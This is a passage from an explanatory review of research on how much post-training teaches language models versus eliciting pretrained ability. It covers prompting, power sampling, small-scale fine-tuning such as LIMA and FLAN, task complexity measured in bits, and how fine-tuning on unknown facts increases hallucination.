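A prompt can also supply information the model lacks. If someone puts a company's unpublished staff list in the prompt, the model can recite the names even though it didn't learn them in pretraining. This objection applies less to URIAL, because its three example answers contain almost nothing that would help with most of the test questions.

Zhao and colleagues tested what the examples contribute by altering them. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 with the proper question-answer pairs and 6.94 with the answers alone. When they paired each question with an answer from an unrelated category, the score fell to 4.13, below the 6.52 it reached without examples. The model appears to take its manner of answering from the examples, and bad examples mislead it. But that manner is itself information, and the sample refusal supplies a disposition that developers normally instil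 by post-training. URIAL shows that a base model needs little information to behave like an assistant, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure prompts in bits.

### Power sampling

A sampling rule brings in much less from outside than a prompt does. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the question as it was and drew responses from what they call the power distribution:

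p_α(y|x) = p0(y|x)^α / Σ p0(y′|x)^α,

where p0 is the base model's distribution, the sum runs over all possible responses y′, and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, the value they used, a response that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. Nothing checks whether a response is correct. The method relies on correct solutions tending to have a higher probability than incorrect ones.

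Lowering the temperature, a standard setting that makes sampling less random, has a related effect, but it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one response, with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three, each with probability 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each full response, which gives A more weight (0.4² = 0.16) than B (3 × 0.2² = 0.12). Low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each opening, which gives 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B. It is therefore more likely to choose B, although each response that starts with B is half as likely as the one that starts with A.

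Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and replaces the old version y with the new version y′ with probability

min{1, [p0(y′|x)^α q(y|y′)] / [p0(y|x)^α q(y′|y)]},

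where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. After ten such attempts the model writes the next block. With enough attempts, the samples would follow the power distribution exactly. For a typical response of 679 tokens, the method generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and it incurs that cost again for every question.

The comparison was with GRPO training on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. MATH500 tests the same kind of problem, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These are the percentages correct with one answer per question:

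| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
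| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain for both models. Low temperature alone recovered 67% for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one, so a large part of the improvement didn't require the new algorithm. Power sampling's higher scores on HumanEval are weaker evidence, because the GRPO training used mathematics and not code. Karan and Du also report that power sampling produced more varied answers than GRPO across repeated attempts and beat it on pass@k.

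These results are strong evidence that most of GRPO's improvement on MATH500 did not require teaching the model anything new. Similar average scores could still come from solving different problems, and the frozen weights include whatever mathematics Alibaba added in mid-training. *What Fundamentally Does Reinforcement Learning Do?*, a set of notes from 2026, also cautions that Qwen2.5 models can behave unusually. The third model that Karan and Du tested, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, does little to remove that worry. Its developer had already post-trained it, and GRPO barely improved its mathematics and made its coding worse, so GRPO was easy to beat.

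### Power sampling in 2026

Several groups have since made the method faster. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that each token's probability under the power distribution is proportional to its low-temperature probability times a factor for how likely its continuations are. Estimating this factor from short trial continuations cut the delay more than tenfold, and their method matched or beat GRPO in several settings. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that developing several candidate responses in parallel is up to 17.6 times as fast as the original sampler, with accuracy at least as good.

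*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reproduces the gains but disputes the explanation. It finds that, with realistic amounts of computing, the samplers do not reach the power distribution and mostly search for probable text. A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It writes 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 70.6% with Power-SMC and 70.0% with the simple rule. Which explanation is right matters little for the question of what post-training teaches, since the correct solutions came from frozen weights either way.

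Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly. They used the penalised objective from the theory above with the reward set to β(α − 1) log p0(y|x), which makes the optimum, p0 exp(R/β), proportional to p0^α. Training failed for Qwen2.5-7B because its responses became far too short. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so short responses have an advantage, which imperfect samplers partly hide. The same method raised the MATH500 score of the instruct version, which had learned sensible lengths in post-training, from 73.1% to 78.4%.

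Harder problems expose a more basic limit. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared power sampling with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. On MATH500, power sampling improved two small instruct models and was sometimes competitive. On problems from AIME and HMMT, two difficult mathematics competitions, it did worse than ordinary sampling with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whereas reinforcement learning improved that model. (All three models were already post-trained, so these results concern what further training adds to an instruct model.)

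A likely reason, based on the formulas, is that when the most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model choose it even more often, even if a correct solution would turn up in a few thousand ordinary samples. In the earlier example, a correctness reward raised the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one from 1:500 to about 44:1. Power sampling with α = 4 would lower them to about 1:60 billion.

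## Experiments that vary the amount of supervised fine-tuning

Besides prompting and sampling from a base model without further training, researchers can fine-tune it on a limited amount of data and see how much its behaviour changes. If a few examples are enough for good performance on a hard task, most of the ability must have come from pretraining, because so few examples can't have contained all of it. If performance keeps rising with more examples, fine-tuning may be teaching the model something new or making an existing ability more reliable.

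### Testing on kinds of task left out of training

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first large experiments of this kind. They fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion weights on 62 existing datasets and called the result FLAN. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. SFT on tasks phrased this way became known as instruction tuning.

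Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether FLAN could do tasks that were not in its fine-tuning data. Some earlier studies had counted a task as unseen if its particular dataset was missing from training, but they used a stricter definition for FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, reading comprehension and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and left out the whole cluster they were going to test. When they tested inference, they also left out paraphrasing, because the two are so similar. They therefore fine-tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested.

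Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. FLAN also beat its base model on most datasets, but on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks that mostly asked the model to finish a sentence. This suggests that FLAN had mainly learned to follow instructions, since a base model can finish a sentence without being told to.

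When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data and kept the inputs and outputs, performance on held-out tasks was substantially worse, so practice on many tasks did not by itself explain the gains. Adding more clusters of training tasks generally helped, with no sign of levelling off at seven clusters. Instruction tuning improved held-out performance for models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. The size at which instruction tuning starts to help probably depends on the model and the data, since Wei and colleagues note that Sanh and colleagues found gains in 2021 in a similar experiment with an 11-billion-weight model, later known as T0.

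"Unseen" here means only that a task was left out of fine-tuning. FLAN's base model had already been trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia, which probably included many translations and questions with answers. Wei and colleagues found no evidence that test examples in the pretraining data had much effect on the scores, but the model could have learned the same kinds of task from other examples. FLAN therefore shows that fine-tuning on some tasks can improve performance on others, but not that the others were new to the model.

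In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared models of very different sizes. Their labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model presumably knew fewer facts and had weaker skills, so the labellers must have valued something else, most likely that it did what they asked. (InstructGPT had also been through RLHF, so SFT cannot take all the credit.)

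### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues tested their superficial alignment hypothesis with only 1,000 examples in total, whereas FLAN's training data included up to 30,000 from a single dataset. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 examples themselves, and added 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They varied the prompts but kept all the responses in the style of a helpful assistant, for example by discarding forum answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

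They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA on this set and called the result LIMA. As training continued, LIMA got worse at predicting held-out forum answers, but its own responses got better, so the researchers chose the final version by hand, using 50 other prompts.

In the main test, crowd workers saw LIMA's response to a prompt next to another model's and chose the better one, or neither if there was no significant difference. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts and took the other 70 from Reddit. The workers rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and in 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response outright 57% of the time. The most direct comparison is with a version of the same LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on the 52,000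 examples of the Alpaca dataset. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, despite its much smaller training set.

Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on sixteen times as many forum examples did not raise the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave its responses, whereas filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although all its training examples were single exchanges. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are probably too few to teach a model conversation from scratch, so this is good evidence that LLaMA learned much of the ability in pretraining.

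LIMA's safety results were less convincing. Its training set contained 13 examples of full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

LIMA's main limitation is that its ratings compared responses as a whole, with no separate scores for factual accuracy, mathematics or code. Even the result that more data did not help comes from helpfulness grades given by a single model. LIMA therefore supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for being a pleasant and useful assistant, which is only a small part of the "capabilities" in the hypothesis.

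### Training without the instructions

Even a thousand examples may contain more information than a model needs. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on only the responses from LIMA, with each instruction left blank, so the models could not learn from this training which response belongs to which request.

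The comparison models were the same base models fine-tuned normally on LIMA's data. AlpacaEval, an automatic judge, chose between the two models' responses and corrected for length. A score of 50% would mean that the models were equally good. The Llama model trained only on responses won 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model without fine-tuning. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo is a particularly useful test because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its pretraining.

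Hewitt and colleagues think base models already know which response belongs to which instruction, but give all good responses too little probability to produce them. To check this, they paired each instruction x with its own response y and with a response y′ to some other instruction, and counted how often

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x).

This held for 80.4% of pairs in base Llama and 77.4% after instruction tuning, so the tuning did not improve the matching. It mostly made responses of that general kind more likely.

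The responses didn't even have to be suitable. Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a single type of task and then gave them general requests. These are the win rates against the normally tuned models:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
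| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems could answer in prose when asked how US states got their names. The model fine-tuned on mathematics also answered general requests mostly normally, but still tended to end with four hash signs and a number. The model fine-tuned on chess was the exception and answered nearly everything with a chess game.

A final experiment left the Llama weights unchanged and multiplied the model's next-token probabilities by those of a small set of handwritten rules. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, discouraged repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. One of these changes lowered the probability of "I", which the base model tended to use to begin mistaken refusals. With the rules, Llama won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered this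 to between 10% and 16%.

None of these rules contains information about recipes or biographies, so the content of the answers had to come from the base model. But 24.4% is well below 50%, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample answers they print really good. The rules get a base model to start behaving like an assistant, but not a very good one. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a developer who fine-tunes a model for one narrow purpose may accidentally produce a general chatbot, and should test its safety accordingly.

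### Where more examples keep helping

LIMA and these follow-up experiments all relied on judgements of whole responses. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used benchmarks with definite scores. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples of mathematics, code, instruction-following and multihop questions, which require several facts in sequence. For example, to answer what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the model must first identify her as Shirley Temple and then recall her position.

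Scores on all four kinds of task followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. A hundred examples would then already give 40% of the score that 10,000 give. The pattern therefore supports both sides to some extent. Performance doesn't level off after a few hundred examples, but the early examples add much more than the later ones. (The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.) Models that started out better also stayed ahead, and larger models gained more from additional data.

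Raghavendra and colleagues tested LIMA's claim by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task each. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy got 46.5%. On multihop questions, the LIMA copy got 21% and the multihop copy got 36%, although that test had only 100 questions.

They then had GPT-4o compare the responses using LIMA's instructions for judges. In mathematics, it preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time, even though the LIMA copy was wrong far more often. A judge may therefore favor a response for its style even when the question has a definite answer and the response gets it wrong. This is a serious problem for using win rates as evidence about capabilities, including the win rates reported by LIMA and by Hewitt and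 colleagues.

Raghavendra and colleagues next collected incorrect answers from base models and from copies trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set, then had GPT-4o label the errors. Most of the improvement in formatting came with the first 100 examples, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more data. In Llama-3-8B, the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors very closely (r² of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for multihop questions), but it also tracked formatting errors fairly closely (r² of 0.93 and 0.83). Four levels of training are too few to separate the two by correlation, so the error counts themselves are better evidence.

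Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, which seems right if the hypothesis means that a few examples are enough for any task. But their results do not show that SFT taught the models reasoning they could not do before, because the error rate would also fall if the models only became more reliable at problems they could already solve. To tell the difference, they would have needed to give the base models many attempts at the same problems.

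In his Interconnects post, Lambert makes a related criticism of LIMA. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its scores on chat evaluations, but that the gains don't always carry over to harder capabilities, which is why Meta would not train its Llama chat models on such a dataset alone. He notes that performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples from the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2, but he still takes this as support for elicitation because most of the improvement came early. He adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can do far better on mathematics than SFT on millions of examples, which would be strange if the model had to learn the mathematics from the training data.

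### Training only the output layer

Another way to limit fine-tuning is to restrict which weights can change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (not the group that studied coverage), trained only the output layer. This is the last step of the network, which turns an internal vector h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

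scores = (W + ΔW)h.

They kept W and all the earlier layers of the base model fixed and trained only the adjustment ΔW. Training could therefore change which token the model chose for a given h, but not how the model computed h from the text. They use the term "superficial knowledge" for whatever can be learned by training ΔW alone.

They trained ΔW by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's probabilities. For each token, they minimised the KL divergence between the probabilities of Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and those of the base model with the adjusted output layer. The adjustment could therefore learn only what the chat model had learned, not information from a new set of answers.

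The table compares the result with the base and chat versions, and with the base model fine-tuned on LIMA's data. AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests, and lower harm scores on it are better. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are both true and informative.

| Model and test | Base | LIMA data | Output layer only | Chat version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, AdvBench harm score | 3.84 | 4.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
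| 13B, AdvBench harm score | 4.34 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 51% | 55% | 71% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 3.7% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, GSM8K | 6.6% | 11.4% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

Changing only the output layer was enough to match the chat version on harmful requests. The rest of the network had not changed, so everything the base model had learned about harmful subjects was still in its weights. Fine-tuning on LIMA's data instead made the models somewhat more harmful, which fits OpenAI's warning about instruction-following and misuse.

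In mathematics, the output layer recovered 53% of the chat version's gain for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. In one problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just added the three prices. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and got the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694. The new layer had given the model the habit of working through the steps, which improved its answer even though the total was still wrong.

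The two models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the output layer removed nearly all of that difference. Later tokens were harder to match. Lin and colleagues also found, by comparing tokens, that the models diverged most near the beginning.

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety but not for reasoning. Their conclusion about safety is convincing for ordinary harmful requests. Their conclusion about reasoning depends on how they define "superficial", because an ability that the output layer can't bring out may still be in the base model. For example, a model that already knows how to add could still need small changes in earlier layers to do long additions reliably.

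### Measuring adaptation in bits

These studies limit adaptation in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a common measure, which they call task complexity. Suppose T is a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T_δ | θ) = min{length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ},

where P_θ is a program P that can use the model. In words, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model's help. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks would require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. They do not set a cut-off for "short", because they see no principled way to choose one.

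Nobody can compute this minimum in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways and measured the shortest that worked.

| Method | What the program contains | What it does when run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Compressed training examples | Unpacks them, fine-tunes the model and answers the questions |
| Weights | A small set of extra weights, called an adapter | Adds them to the model and answers the questions |
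| Prompt | Compressed instructions or examples | Puts them before each question |

The script counts towards the length, but standard software libraries do not. The model also helps compress the text. A passage to which it assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Examples to which the model assigns high probability therefore add little to the program's length.

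The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, somewhat longer ones contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters. On GSM8K, the pretrained models alone scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. If this program was a prompt, as most of the shortest ones were, the script took up 3,704 bits and the prompt about 650. A prompt that small is far too short to hold the solutions to more than a thousand test problems, so the model must already have been able to do most of the mathematics. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

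The best results needed much longer programs. Olmo3-7B's highest GSM8K score after pretraining was 67.6%, with a program of about 5 million bits. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, levelled off at 58.4% only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to get it. Pretraining contributed a great deal, since the best score they could get from an Olmo3-7B with random weights was 1.1%.

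However, 6.2 gigabytes is about the size of SmolLM3 at 16 bits per weight. A program that long could replace all of the model's weights with those of the post-trained version, which would score 82.8%. So the 58.4% plateau reflects the training methods and data the researchers tried, not the limit of what a program of that length could achieve.

Raghavendra and colleagues, like Lambert, object that performance keeps improving with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use task complexity to reply that this is compatible with their version of the hypothesis, because a high score may take much more information to reach than a moderate one. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph, brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and even their largest programs did not do substantially better. They suggest that gaining the last few points may take considerably more information.

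They disagree with Chen and colleagues, arguing that an output layer is a poor test of superficiality. Training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B produced longer programs and lower scores than other methods. An output layer has many weights (about 131 million in Llama-2-7B), so storing changes to it takes far more space than storing a prompt. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single linear layer can bring it out.

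The lengths they report are only upper bounds, because someone might find a shorter program. They also could not estimate how long a program would have to be without any pretrained model, so they cannot calculate how much of the information a task requires is in the model. They acknowledge that some of the apparent effect of post-training may come from direct practice for the tests, because the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included material from the GSM8K training set and examples built on the rules of the instruction-following benchmark.

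The two versions of each model also differ in mid-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "pretrained" for a model at the end of its first training stage, which was 8 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training. Those tokens may account for much of the rise from 58.4% to 82.8%, so the whole rise shouldn't be attributed to post-training.

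A short program can also give a model new knowledge or skills instead of eliciting what it already has. An unpublished staff list of 100 names would take only about 3,000 bits, at 30 bits per name, but the model would be getting the names from the prompt. Running time doesn't count towards the program's length, so a short script could run weeks of reinforcement learning on problems of increasing length. That could teach the model something new, as in the earlier example of the 30-step problem.

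## Experiments on teaching facts by fine-tuning

A model can read names from a staff list in its prompt, but it can give them without the list only if training has stored them in its weights. Facts are a good test of whether post-training can teach, because each question has a definite answer and researchers can check beforehand whether the base model can give it. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining. That could be true of models as developers usually train them, even if fine-tuning can add facts when used for that purpose.

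### Sorting facts by what the base model can answer

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's base model PaLM 2-S to answer short factual questions from memory. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the Wikidata database. Before fine-tuning, the researchers put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four similar questions with their answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

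| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Right only in random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
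| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A fact counts as new, or Unknown, if the base model gets it wrong in all 170 attempts. The Unknown category seems to contain few facts the base model already knew, because after fine-tuning on other questions, the models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown facts, for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions were about other people and places, so the training facts could not help answer them. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. At that point, leaving the Unknown facts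 out of the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. By epoch 50 the model answered every training question correctly, including the Unknown ones, but it did worse on the test than it had earlier.

A simple formula fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned, and U is the same for Unknown facts. Suppose half the set is Unknown. Once the model has learned the known half, learning the other half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its early peak to 38.8% at epoch 50. The researchers call these new errors hallucinations, meaning wrong answers to questions that the base model could answer. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were not in the training data.

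They also trained on one category at a time. The table gives the accuracy on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones.

| Training facts | All questions, early stop | HighlyKnown, early stop | All questions, epoch 50 | HighlyKnown, epoch 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 98.7% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 98.4% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 95.0% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
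| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

A model trained only on Unknown facts and stopped early still got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions right, so it could learn how to answer from examples of facts it didn't know. With longer training, it lost over 40% of those answers. MaybeKnown facts made the best training set, because they raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. This improvement came from eliciting knowledge, since the base model already gave those answers with some prompts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does more than teach style, because the choice of examples affects how well a model uses the facts it has.

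Replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know" removed most of the damage from long training. A model trained this way on the half-and-half mixture answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stop and got 61.8% of those right. At epoch 50, it was just as accurate on the questions it answered. At the early stop, it correctly answered about 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it avoided many errors but also withheld some correct answers.

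### Learning the format before the facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three open models and separated learning the format from learning the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

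The model learned the question format in the first one or two epochs, by which point it correctly answered nearly all the known training questions and 93% of the held-out ones. As it then learned the Unknown facts, its held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, and the decline stopped once it had learned them. When the researchers trained it on known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts must have caused the loss. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost 11 to 12 points on HighlyKnown facts and 18 to 19 on MaybeKnown facts, which they had known less reliably before fine-tuning.

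However, training only on well-known facts lowered the small model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from roughly 16% to 4% or 5%, whereas training on the mixture with Unknown facts left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make the model worse at retrieving the hard ones.

They next restricted which weights could change. In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward networks to storing facts.

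| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | none to learn | 95.8% |

With attention alone, the model learned the format and almost none of the facts. It also answered 94.6% of the known training questions, so it was not simply failing to learn. When the researchers trained smaller groups of weights, held-out accuracy generally fell as the number of new facts rose. Training one part of the feed-forward networks, for example, taught 24.2% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 88.3%. (The paper is inconsistent about attention. An appendix on the larger models claims that training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, while the results for the small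 model show that it does. The finding may not carry over to larger models.)

Self-distillation allowed the model to learn the facts with much less damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch and froze a copy of it as the teacher. They then continued with the full mixture, using the loss

loss = L_answers + λ KL(teacher ‖ model),

where L_answers is the ordinary SFT loss, the KL divergence compares next-token probabilities on the same training text, and λ was 1. This resembles the penalty for drift in RLHF. The model learned the new facts about as fast as before, and its held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below the peak. Methods that limited the changes to the weights themselves, including a popular one called LoRA, ended with held-out accuracy between 80% and 84%.

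Ordinary instruction data had a similar but smaller effect. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, in which facts appear only incidentally, the 1.5B model's accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the peak. The drop was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge preferred the first model's responses to reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation, 47.2% for attention-only training and 38.8% for the base model. That test had only 200 instructions, so the differences among the three trained models mean little.

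### Why new facts displace old ones

There are several possible reasons for the loss. Training on answers a model cannot know may teach it a general habit of guessing, the explanation Gekhman and colleagues favoured. The model may also be running out of capacity to store facts, or new facts may interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way.

Kaplan and colleagues compared these explanations by teaching the model which country each made-up place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of them. Its accuracy on held-out real facts fell by 39 points after a million facts about city-like names, but by at most 4 after a million facts about random identifiers. A lack of room should have caused similar losses in both cases.

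They then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of an identifier. The more closely the base model's internal vectors for the names resembled those for real cities, the more it forgot after learning 10,000 facts:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
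| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory. Let k be the vector for a place and u the vector for a possible answer. A matrix W stores the facts, and the score for answer y to a question about place x is u_y · W k_x. One small training step on a new place n with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old place o by

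η [u_y · (u_a − ū)] (k_n · k_o),

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor measures how similar the two places are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan if the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are alike. One such step rarely matters, because Milan's country changes only when a wrong answer overtakes "Italy", but thousands of steps can add up. The formula also suggests why self-distillation works better than limits on the weights. It directly discourages changes in the model's answers, whereas a limit on the weights treats harmful and harmless changes alike.

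This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. A model can easily tell an identifier from a name, so it could learn to guess only when it sees an identifier. Both effects may contribute.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the model processes the question. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of the 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. When they replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as university, with questions about the 1,000 people left out of the first stage, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world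 questions also fell, though less. Even a few unknown facts seriously reduced accuracy if the fine-tuning data contained no known facts of the same kind.

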